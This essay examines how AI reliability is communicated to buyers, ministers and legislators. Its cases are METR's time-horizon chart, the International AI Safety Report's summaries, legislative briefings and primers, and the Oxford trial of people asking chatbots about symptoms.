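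Epoch AI gave two more reasons. The first is that real tasks often need a success rate of 95 percent or higher, which makes the horizon much shorter. The second is that real tasks come bundled together. A model can write a fluent reply to a job offer, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job. METR's tasks leave out this difficulty by design, because the person and the agent start from the same complete instructions. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

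Recent data from companies point the same way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's records of AI at work with extrapolations of METR's chart. One extrapolation put the 80 percent horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. People outside METR derived the extrapolation from a different index of model ability, so the discrepancy is stronger evidence against the extrapolation than against the chart. Staff may also have given the agents some tasks that nobody could have completed. But the gap is large enough to remain after allowing for both objections. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive, so a 50 percent horizon of around two hours can coexist with an 80 percent horizon of a few minutes.

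Two models can also differ greatly at one threshold and only slightly at the other. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 percent horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 25 for GPT-5. A buyer who saw only the 50 percent figure would have expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be far more dependable than GPT-5.

METR publishes both horizons, and the two have followed very similar trends over the years, so it is reasonable to use a single number to track progress. But a buyer needs to know how often one model succeeds at one kind of work, which the long-run trend doesn't show.

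### The chart and the communication standard

METR does not name an audience or a decision for the chart, though its priority is evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI. The chart works well for forecasters and for legislators deciding how soon to act. A decision about relying on AI also depends on the success rate, the test conditions, the kind of task and the consequences of an error. METR gives the success rate and test conditions in detail. It describes the kind of task in the accompanying text, but people often share the chart without that text. It does not give the consequences of an error, and could not have, because the tasks come from so many settings.

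METR has done more than most to find out what readers believe, although only after publication. Its FAQ begins with whether the time horizon is how long an agent can act autonomously, and later covers whether an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. The questions presumably come from people who follow AI closely, so interviews with legislative staff or buyers might reveal other misunderstandings.

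The wording is harder to fix. "Hours" is a plain word, but it causes the most basic misreading, because people normally use hours to describe how long a worker works. A label such as "difficulty, in hours of a skilled person's time" would be clumsier but probably clearer. Nobody seems to have published a comprehension test of the chart, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could show people a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours, then ask how long the model would take to do a two-hour job and how many of ten such jobs it would get right.

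### A version for a procurement officer

A procurement officer, who decides what an organization buys, needs results for the jobs the organization wants done. The test that Hong ran on Epoch AI's own office work is a good precedent. For the council that was considering AI for its planning letters, a one-page version might look like this, with invented results from 100 past cases of each job:

| Job | Serious errors in 100 cases | Plausible true error rate | Checking pays above | What to do |
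|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting acknowledgment letters | 3 | 1–9% | 10% | Use without checking |
| Summarizing objections | 2 | 0–7% | 4.4% | Test on more cases |
| Copying details from scanned forms | 20 | 13–29% | 5% | Check every form |

The summaries had the fewest errors, but the officer should wait before using AI for them. A missed objection can do serious harm, and 100 cases are too few to show that the true error rate is below 4.4 percent. The letters had slightly more errors but are safe to send, because a mistake in one does little harm.

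The page would also need the model's name and version, the test date, and a note on what counted as a serious error. If the council were buying a coding agent, it could add rows for tasks of different lengths, and METR's method of timing skilled people would be useful for this. Before relying on the page, the council could give a few officers a copy with the last column blank and ask them to fill it in.

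## The International AI Safety Report's summaries for policymakers

Ministers' advisers may well read the *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on sources that few ministers will study themselves, such as METR's chart and developers' system cards. World leaders asked for such a report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government commissioned it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition on February 3, 2026, shortly before another summit, this one in India.

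Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 people, led by Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, wrote it. They had full discretion over the content and made no specific policy recommendations. They aimed to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may pass a useless or harmful rule, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

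Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. An advisory panel and a group of senior researchers then reviewed a consolidated draft, along with representatives of companies and civil society groups. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a panel member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on Bengio's website).

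These reviewers were well placed to catch factual errors but could not stand in for the policymakers who would read the summaries. Australia's panel member was the research director of Data61, part of the national science agency, according to *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. He or she presumably knows far more about AI than most ministers. The panel gave "technical feedback only". The "extensive consultation" Bengio mentions in a foreword was about which risks to cover. The safety report itself describes its review process in detail but mentions no test on policymakers or their staff, and nobody seems to have published one for any of the summaries.

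The International AI Safety Report is available in several lengths. The full text runs to about 150 pages before the glossary and references, and its sections open with a box of key information. It also has a one-page list of key developments and a three-page executive summary near the front. The team produced a separate extended summary for policymakers. A press release is the shortest version.

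Other organizations condense the material further. On its page, the Australian department says that capabilities have improved and that systems can malfunction, but not that performance is uneven. IISD, a policy institute, wrote that the report "recommends" layering several approaches to managing risk, although the report's writers took care not to recommend policies.

### One finding at four depths

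Suppose a minister for social security asks an adviser to find out whether an AI agent could make small changes to the software that pays benefits. The relevant finding is the length of software tasks that agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The adviser's answer would depend on which part of the material they read.

| Where the adviser looks | Task length | Success rate | Likely conclusion |
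|---|---|---|---|
| Section on current capabilities | Just over two hours; 25 minutes | 50%; 80% | Have a programmer check everything |
| Key developments | About half an hour | "Reliably" | Hand over short jobs without checking |
| Executive summary | None | None | Ask someone else |
| Press release | "Multiple hours" | None | Hand over half a day's work |

Suppose the department has 100 changes to make that would each take a programmer half an hour. An adviser who understands "reliably" as 98 times in 100 would expect two failures, but at a success rate of 80 percent there would be 20. An adviser who had read only the press release, reprinted in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), might give AI 100 two-hour jobs, and about 50 would fail. Real results would probably be worse, because the test tasks were tidier than most office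 work.

The full figures show that the agent can still save time if someone checks its work. Suppose that checking a change takes a fifth of the time needed to write it, and that the check catches every failure. For the half-hour jobs, checking would take 10 hours and redoing the failures another 10, compared with 50 hours for doing everything by hand. For the two-hour jobs, where the agent gets half the work wrong, the total would be 140 hours instead of 200. An adviser needs the success rate to calculate these savings.

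Both short versions are defensible because they refer to "some" tasks, and GPT-5 completed some of METR's two-hour tasks on every attempt. But the adviser cannot tell whether the department's jobs are among them.

Including the success rate would have taken little space. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave success rates in a short article from October 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They wrote that agents could complete tasks of over two hours "with 50% reliability" and succeeded less than 40 percent of the time in realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service. The sentence in the key developments could have read: "In tests in 2025, the best agents completed about 80 percent of self-contained software jobs that take a programmer half an hour and about half of those that take two hours." That is three words longer than the original, though it leaves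 out the comparison with the year before.

The half-hour figure went out of date less than the two-hour one. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured before the second edition came out, more than doubled GPT-5's 50 percent horizon but added only two minutes to the 80 percent horizon. An adviser deciding what to delegate would therefore have been better off with the half-hour figure, as long as it came with the 80 percent success rate.

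The box of key information also omits the success rate from a forecast for 2030. According to the box, if current trends continue, AI will be able to complete software tasks that would take engineers several days. In the section's main text, the forecast is for an 80 percent success rate, which "likely falls below the standards required" for unsupervised use in many professions. The forecast also extends the trend to task lengths for which there were few measurements. Days before publication, METR disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

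Even the full text describes time horizons incorrectly in its section on loss of control, which refers to the "time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate". METR's staff had warned against this misreading of the hours in January.

### What "jagged" conveys

The International AI Safety Report uses "jagged" for uneven performance in every version, from the press release to the full text, and usually explains the term where it appears. According to the executive summary, leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones". This is a good sentence because it contradicts what people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments tended to assume, that the tasks they find easy are also easy for AI.

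However, readers also need to know which tasks AI fails at. The executive summary gives three examples, without failure rates: counting objects in an image, spatial reasoning, and recovering from simple mistakes during long tasks. Only the last is very relevant to the benefits software.

The section on current capabilities has better material. In one study, AI models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. An official in Kenya or Indonesia, both of which have nominees on the advisory panel, would see from this why a good result in an American test might not carry over. The closest point in the box of key information is that performance tends to decline in languages other than English, and the executive summary doesn't cover the subject.

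The executive summary includes the "evaluation gap", its term for the difference between how AI performs in tests and how useful or risky it is in practice. This may be the summary's most valuable idea for anyone who buys software, since vendors often quote test scores. The full text gives examples. One study found that an AI agent's code worked but still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it. In another, AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19 percent, though they thought it was speeding them up.

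A separate five-page section covers reliability. It is strong on the consequences of errors, with cases such as lawyers citing precedents that did not exist and bereaved passengers reading about a reduced fare that an airline did not offer. It also explains that errors are more dangerous with agents because an agent acts on its own output, so people have fewer chances to step in before an error does harm.

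The section gives few error rates, and they are hard to use. In one study, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions, but the section does not name the models or explain how the researchers chose the questions. If the questions were unusually hard, 19 percent would overstate the rate in ordinary use. The section concludes that no combination of methods achieves the high reliability that "critical domains" require, but it gives no figure for any of these domains. A health minister could reasonably take this as a reason for caution, but would need a number to judge a particular product.

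The International AI Safety Report also doesn't give "reliably" a fixed meaning. In the key developments, the word describes a success rate of about 80 percent. In the section on reliability, even leading agents are "still sufficiently unreliable to pose risks", so someone who read both might reasonably be unsure which to believe.

### The table of what AI can and cannot do

The section on current capabilities has a table listing five kinds of task that "most experts agree" AI can perform and five that it cannot. The report cites no survey of experts to support this. An adviser can read the table in a minute, and seeing strengths next to weaknesses helps counter a vendor's marketing. But the table gives no success rates or dates, so every entry reads as a general truth, which readers tend to apply broadly.

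Ten months later, the five "cannot" entries have aged very differently.

| AI cannot … (February 2026) | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solve mathematics and science problems that need novel insight | Overtaken |
| Carry out multi-day projects independently | Overtaken for some software work |
| Write without false statements, with very high reliability | Still true |
| Do useful work with robots, such as housework | Probably still true |
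| Perform as well in languages with much less presence online than English | Probably still true |

The entry on novel insight was the first to become inaccurate. In July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the recent solution of a longstanding open problem in mathematics. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had helped to solve others, and Claude Fable 5.2 later solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The entry was already doubtful in February, because the same section mentions AI systems that had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human designs. The section attributes such advances partly to the software around the models, but a science minister deciding what to fund would hardly care whether the model or the software was responsible.

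The entry on multi-day projects is now too sweeping, and "cannot do reliably" would have stayed true for longer than "cannot". In May, METR set a limit of 16 hours, or two working days, on its measurements. A model at that level completes about half of the software tasks that would take a person that long. The entry is still a sensible guide for most other work. OpenAI's agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

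The entry on false statements still holds, partly because "very high reliability" is not defined by a number. On robots, the full text is again more informative than the table. It reports that some robots could already follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, but that they struggled with odd-shaped objects and surprises. There is little new evidence either way. In August, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that Meta was testing robots on technicians' tasks in data centers, but testing does not show that the robots succeeded, and a data center is more orderly than a kitchen. The languages entry is a comparison, so it could remain true even if performance improved greatly in every language. A ministry that works in Amharic would have to run its own test to find out how well AI performs in that language.

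Earlier editions contain similar lists, but a reader comparing them would see no progress in avoiding false statements, even though the section on reliability reports that such errors have generally become less likely. The standard seems to have risen as the systems improved. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) included "reliably avoiding false statements" in its list of things AI cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) changed this to "consistently avoiding" them, and the 2026 edition added "very high reliability".

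The coding entries even seem to show AI getting worse. In 2025, AI could perform "small- to medium-sized software engineering tasks", and in 2026 it could write code for "narrow, well-defined" ones. But over the same year, the length of tasks that agents could complete with an 80 percent success rate roughly tripled. A success rate beside each entry would have made clear whether AI had improved.

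### Updates since February

In their October article, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that the field was moving "far too fast" for an annual report. The team issued two shorter Key Updates to the 2025 edition. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk, according to *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The second, on managing the risks, followed in November. Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates", as quoted in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

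No Key Update to the 2026 edition seems to have appeared. Bengio also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on July 1. Reliability falls within one of its seven subject areas, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is separate, and its report does not revise the February table. An adviser who opens the 2026 edition this month will find a synthesis of evidence from before December 2025, including a statement that AI cannot do something it has since done several times.

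### How well the summaries serve a policymaker

The summaries are explicitly written for policymakers, who do face the evidence dilemma. They work well for a legislator deciding how soon to regulate, because they give the direction of progress, the range of possible futures up to 2030, and the main disagreements among experts. In each section on risks, the full text also discusses the choices policymakers face, such as who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm.

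The summaries are much less useful for deciding whether a department should rely on AI for a particular job. The full text has several of the facts that such a decision depends on, including success rates and how the test tasks differed from real work. Most of these are missing from the summaries, which are the versions busy people read. A summary has to leave things out, but these keep the task length and omit the success rate, without which the task length means little.

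The summaries use plainer language than any system card. The writers explain "hallucinations", "AI agents" and "jagged" where they use them, but the ordinary word "reliably" is the most likely to mislead readers. They also anticipate some mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that a high test score guarantees useful work. But they seem to have relied on their own knowledge of what policymakers believe, and the radon team's experience suggests that experts miss some of those beliefs.

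### Whether testing can keep up

The obvious objection to testing the summaries on readers is that it would take too long. Interviews, a survey and several rounds of revision could easily take most of a year, and the table's entry on novel insight stayed accurate for about five months at most. A minister would be better served by an untested summary of current models than by a clear account of last year's.

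Beliefs about how AI's reliability varies change more slowly than test scores. An adviser's understanding of "reliably" does not depend on which model is in the lead. Some of the patterns the writers need to explain have also lasted for several years. AI still fails at some tasks people find easy, does worse on longer tasks, and performs better in tests than at work. If the writers found a clear way to explain these patterns, they could reuse it in the next edition with new numbers.

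This reply is mostly right, but it rests on an assumption about beliefs that nobody seems to have tested by asking policymakers the same questions over several years. The Microsoft experiment hints that beliefs do change, since people who followed AI news seemed less bothered by errors on easy tasks than others. The patterns could change too. If AI systems stopped failing at easy tasks, the word "jagged" would be out of date, as the entry on novel insight already is.

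Testing that entry on readers would not have prevented the error either, because its wording was clear and readers who understood it would still have been wrong by the summer. The remedy for that kind of error is to date each entry, state the result it rests on, and make someone responsible for withdrawing it. Correcting one line on a website takes far less work than publishing a new Key Update.

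A small test would catch the worst wording problems. If a sentence misleads one reader in five, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten test readers will misunderstand it. The team had about two months between its evidence cut-off and publication, and it was already collecting comments from reviewers around the world. Ten ministerial advisers could read the sentence about half-hour tasks and estimate how many of 100 such tasks an agent would get right. If most answered 95 or more, the team would still have time to replace "reliably" with "about 80 percent of the time".

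## Briefings on AI for legislators

Few legislators will read the International AI Safety Report, or even its summaries. They are more likely to see an email from a think tank, a short primer, or a brief presentation between meetings. Researchers have run large experiments on whether such briefings get legislators' attention, but very few on whether legislators understand them.

### Stories and facts in 7,300 inboxes

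In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) examined whether stories engage policymakers as well as expert information does, even on a technical subject.

Each office received one of six emails at random. Two of the emails told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two were controls with only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One email in each pair emphasized economic and international competition, and the other emphasized ethics. In one of the stories, police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of facial recognition. The emails also invited offices to a webinar on AI for state legislators.

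Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. They treat the two effects as equal. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about competition, regardless of the legislator's party.

These are relative increases, and few legislators click on anything in this kind of email. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a trial of emails about behavioral health, 3.2 percent of legislators clicked on the policy brief in the first email and 2.3 percent in the second. If 3 percent of offices had responded to the control emails about AI, a 34 percent increase would have raised that to only 4 percent.

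Schiff and Schiff measured clicks and did not ask the offices what they had learned. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an intern, was curious about the link. The links also led to different things, so some of the increase may only mean that a fact sheet or a story is more inviting than an organization's home page. An office that understood the email completely and needed nothing else would have been recorded as unengaged, whereas researchers in the New York radon study counted it in a booklet's favor if readers wanted no further information.

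The experiment was designed to test how a new issue gets onto legislators' agendas, and clicks are a reasonable measure for that. But on a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff add that stories appear to help legislators "get up to speed quickly", which clicks can't show.

The story of Robert Williams, who was arrested after a facial recognition error, shows the harm an error can do and who suffers it, which most documents about AI reliability leave out. But a legislator could come away thinking that facial recognition is usually wrong, or that this was a freak accident, because one arrest doesn't show how often such errors happen. An error rate without the story might seem too small to matter. A follow-up experiment could give some offices the story, some the error rate and some both, then ask how many of 1,000 matches would be wrong and what the police should do before acting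 on one.

Getting answers from legislators would be difficult. When the same team invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey about AI in December 2021, only 129 offices, or about 2 percent, took part (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Offices that volunteer for a survey on AI probably know more about AI than the rest.

Email briefings also tend not to reach the legislators who need them most. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more with the emails, although they presumably had other sources of advice. More encouragingly, offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were also more likely to engage.

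### What legislators learn from experts

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), a study of state budgets by Elizabeth Dorssom, Adam Zelizer and Patricia Kirkland, comes closer to measuring comprehension. It examined what legislators believed about the fiscal effects of policy proposals, how much they learned from expert research, and whether their opinions of the proposals reflected those effects, and it compared the legislators with a large sample of the public.

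The legislators started with inaccurate and biased beliefs. Expert research made their beliefs more accurate and more consistent with the positions they took. They did about as well as the public on knowledge, learning and using what they had learned. Even so, legislators seemed to be acting on accurate beliefs by the time they voted. In Lincoln University of Missouri's *Dr. Elizabeth Dorssom Co-Authors Study on Lawmakers' Understanding of Public Policy Impacts* (2025), Dorssom attributed this more to institutions and legislative processes than to any special expertise or reasoning ability.

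If legislators learn much as other people do, briefing writers can first test their drafts on ordinary readers, who are far easier to recruit. One precedent is the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a short statement for other voters. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* reports tests of 13 such statements in five US states. Without the statement, 44 percent of voters answered factual questions about the measure correctly. Reading it raised that share by about 10 percentage points and cut the share of wrong answers by about 8. Accuracy improved on all but one of the ballot measures. A few hundred words can evidently teach people something about a policy, though many readers will still get the facts wrong.

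The budget study is good evidence that legislators can correct a mistaken belief about a number when an expert supplies a better one. It is weaker evidence about briefings on AI. The fiscal effect of a bill is usually a sum of money, and legislatures employ people to estimate it. An AI system's reliability varies by task and may change with the next release. Legislators may also share some of the public's misconceptions about how AI works, such as the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, and a better number wouldn't correct those. Legislators probably learn something from a good briefing on AI, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

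An earlier experiment by Zelizer shows why researchers cannot tell whether legislators understood a briefing just from how they act afterwards. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* says that Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills picked at random from 16. According to Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, the briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill but not those who were unlikely to support it. The legislators who were not persuaded may have fully understood the briefing and still disagreed.

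Legislative processes seem to provide much of the information behind votes, so one of them might be worth copying. Many US legislatures attach an official cost estimate, called a fiscal note, to a bill. A similar note could cover an AI system's reliability. Suppose a bill would let a state agency use AI to decide 200,000 benefit claims a year. In a trial on past claims, the system refused 15 percent of them, and 1 percent of all claims were wrongful refusals. At those rates, it would refuse 30,000 claims a year, 2,000 of them wrongly. If staff spent 20 minutes reviewing each refusal, they would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. If they caught 80 percent of the wrongful refusals, 400 claims a year would still be wrongly refused.

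| | Wrongful refusals a year | Extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 0 |
| Review of every refusal | 400 | About 6 |

A legislator could use this table without knowing anything about language models, because the decision is whether to pay six salaries to spare 1,600 people a wrongful refusal. The agency would have to run the trial before the vote, and the note would have to include the margin of error and an estimate of how closely past claims resemble future ones. Such a note would be harder to write for a bill that regulates private companies, because the state may not know their error rates.

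### The Livermore primer

In *AI in Eight Pages*, a general primer, Giera, Gonzales and Donnison (2026) introduce California's lawmakers to AI, its economic opportunities, its risks and the policies under discussion. All three work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research center. The primer received funding from the laboratory's foundation and support from a nonprofit affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce, according to the laboratory's *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers*.

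The main tables are the most useful part. One covers ten sectors of California's economy, listing current and future uses of AI, benefits and concerns. Another explains ten ways AI fails, each with a plain description and an example. For "data drift", the description is that the world has changed and the AI has not learned from new situations, and the example is a navigation tool that suggests a closed road. A legislator who has heard only of hallucinations would learn that AI can also fail because someone deceives it, a server goes down, or a factory changes its lighting.

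The clearest statement about where people can depend on AI comes near the end, in a paragraph on education, where Giera and colleagues write that a mistake may be acceptable in a casual email but not in an update to a legal document. This example works well for legislators because it shows in everyday terms that the stakes matter as well as the error rate. But they give no error rate for either task, or for any other use of AI. The only percentages in the eight pages are about the economy and investment.

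| Use of AI | What Giera and colleagues write | What a legislator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a casual email | A mistake may be acceptable | Very little |
| Updating a legal document | A mistake is not acceptable | How often it makes one, and whether a lawyer would catch it |
| Detecting anomalies in health care | It reduces errors and speeds up care | Which anomalies, and fewer errors than whom |
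| Screening résumés | It may favor familiar résumés over strong new candidates | How many good candidates it rejects, compared with a person |
| Sorting emergency room patients | A server failure can disable it | How often that happens, and what staff do in the meantime |

Some entries in the table are hard to reconcile. For professional services, such as law and consulting, it lists "higher accuracy" as a potential benefit and "accuracy of outputs" as a potential concern. Both could be true of different tasks, but the table doesn't separate them by task. Current uses include contract review and legal analysis, while the example of a hallucination is invented case law that misleads a court. A legislator could infer either that lawyers use AI for legal work and check the results, or that they use it recklessly.

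Giera and colleagues also write that AI is "particularly effective at knowledge-based tasks", and so expect disruption in information technology, finance and law. But OpenAI's agents were far better at one knowledge-based task, monitoring training runs, than at another, writing the code that serves finished models. The primer has no sentence on jagged capabilities like the one in the International AI Safety Report, so its readers have no particular reason to doubt that a system good at one kind of office work will be good at another.

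The primer meets only part of the communication standard, because it names its audience but not a decision. Giera and colleagues cannot legally advocate policies, and the laboratory's government affairs office checked every word to make sure they didn't. They could still name decisions that legislators face. For example, they could write "Before allowing an agency to use AI on benefit claims, ask for its error rate on past claims" without taking a side on whether to allow it.

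The plain language took effort. In The Startup Tri-Valley Podcast's *LLNL's “AI in Eight Pages” Team on Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, the team says it spent a week on the definition of AI and cut table entries to ten words or fewer. Scientific colleagues who reviewed drafts objected that everyone already knew some of the material. The team disagreed, probably rightly, but it seems to have relied on its own judgment of what legislators knew. The other reviewers were policy experts, people with experience of the legislature, and the sponsor.

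Nobody seems to have published a comprehension test of the primer. Giera told the podcast that the legislature had been very receptive and seemed to be "starving for something like it". That is a good sign of demand, but it doesn't show whether legislators understood the primer. The team already has most of what it would need for a test, because it opens its public presentations with quiz questions, such as which sector of California's economy is the largest. It could ask a few questions about reliability before and after a presentation and record the answers.

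An error rate published with its date stays true as a record of what one system did, whereas "AI is effective at knowledge-based tasks" may mean something quite different by 2028. Giera might object that including error rates would make the primer out of date. The team worried about this, and two months after the January release, AI agents became a major topic that the primer doesn't directly cover. Giera thinks everything in it still applies to agents, and the list of failures mostly does.

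### A primer that can change

The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, has an introduction to AI for policy that explains the subject at several levels of depth for different audiences and connects technical concepts to policy questions. It is available as a document and as a website that the center keeps developing.

Tying a concept to a policy question comes closer to naming a decision than anything in the Livermore primer does. A legislator who wants to know what training data is for probably has a bill about training data and can start there. The website also solves part of Giera's problem, because its writers can add a section on agents when agents become important. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (2023), a primer for policymakers from Harvard's Belfer Center, is a fixed document from the year after ChatGPT's release.

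The Livermore primer has its own advantages, since an aide can read all eight pages on the way to a hearing and the examples come from the legislators' own state. Offering several levels of detail helps only if the shortest version includes the facts a decision depends on, and the International AI Safety Report's one-page summary omits the report's success rates. A website that changes also needs a date beside each claim, or two legislators may quote different versions to each other.

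Neither approach is clearly better for conveying reliability. The best arrangement would probably combine a short printed primer with a web page of dated success rates.

### Who briefs the legislators

Legislators have little time and few staff who could check what a briefing leaves out. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff, says aides arrive with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". It is hard to tailor a briefing to a specific decision when the reader doesn't yet have one to make.

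Companies fill some of the gap with their own briefings. Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $48 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, says legislators need someone who can help them understand "what they're not being told". With AI, the missing information would often be the error rate on the task the legislator cares about.

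Congress used to have an office for this purpose. From 1972 until the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, so each report started with an audience and a question, unlike the Livermore primer and most system cards. A board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, which is less than the four companies' spending on lobbying. One advocate of reviving it expects a new version to cost closer to $100 million. A team at the Government Accountability Office has taken over some of the work and grown from 49 people to more than 100, but Kosar considers it only "better than nothing".

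Such an office need not be slow. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch.

In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, one participant recalled that budget cuts had eliminated a research office and left lobbyists as the subject experts. Another said that research often counts for less than how a bill would affect members' districts and who opposes it. A briefing on AI could therefore estimate how many people in each district a given error rate would affect.

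In a 2012 survey of 862 state legislators, described in *Opportunities to improve policy dissemination by tailoring communication materials*, 61 percent gave high priority to understandable research, 61 percent to unbiased research, 58 percent to research that arrived in time for a decision, and 55 percent to brief research. The Livermore team found that legislators and their staff also valued meeting in person. Meetings have a large advantage over documents because the presenter can ask what the listener has understood and correct any misunderstanding on the spot.

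### When a chatbot reads the briefing first

More policymakers are getting information from AI itself. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Of those surveyed, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, which puts AI on par with experts and web searches. Six in ten use it at least once a day. The most common uses were background research on policies (42 percent) and writing and editing documents such as memos (40 percent).

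Using AI daily may affect how reliable policymakers think it is, because they see many answers, but mostly on one kind of work. An aide whose chatbot writes good memos may expect AI to process benefit claims equally well, just as people in Vafa and colleagues' survey generalized from one task to another that only looked related. The survey did not ask about this.

A chatbot may also summarize a briefing before anyone in the office reads it. The Livermore primer offers a small example, because Giera and colleagues had AI summarize its sections. In the section on the economy, they write that people disagree about whether AI will support or replace jobs, and that so far it "appears to be" augmenting human labor. The AI summary states that AI is augmenting human roles and omits the disagreement. None of the summaries includes the comparison between a casual email and a legal document, which is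 the most useful sentence in the primer.

The writer of a briefing can check for this in an afternoon by giving the draft to the chatbots that legislative staff use, asking each for the three main points, and seeing whether the answers include the error rates. If they don't, putting each task and its error rate in the same sentence may make a summary less likely to keep one without the other. The comprehension test should then include some readers who have seen only the chatbot's version.

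## A worked message for people who ask a chatbot about symptoms

The chatbots that legislative staff use for background research also answer questions about chest pain and fevers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial, led from the University of Oxford, to test whether such answers help the public. They published it as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, after releasing a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in April 2025.

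### The Oxford trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

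One group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. The other three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models | People without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Better than people using the models |
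| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same as people using the models |

The gap in the first row is more striking, but the second row is about the decision to seek care. The models were not dependable at that even on their own, and people using them did at least 12 percentage points worse than the models alone. The scoring was strict, since choosing the emergency department when the right answer was an ambulance counted as wrong. Still, participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

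In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right. Of the conditions people finally listed, 39 percent were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

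The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human users did not predict these problems. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on related medical exam questions, but fewer than 20 percent of the people using it succeeded. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the participants had, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

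### What newer studies add

The trial took place in autumn 2024, so its models are now old. One of the researchers acknowledges the common objection that AI moves faster than academic publishing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*. No published trial seems to have given members of the public a 2026 model and measured whether they chose the right level of care. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could have come close. It lists 6,360 participants, who used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to have appeared.

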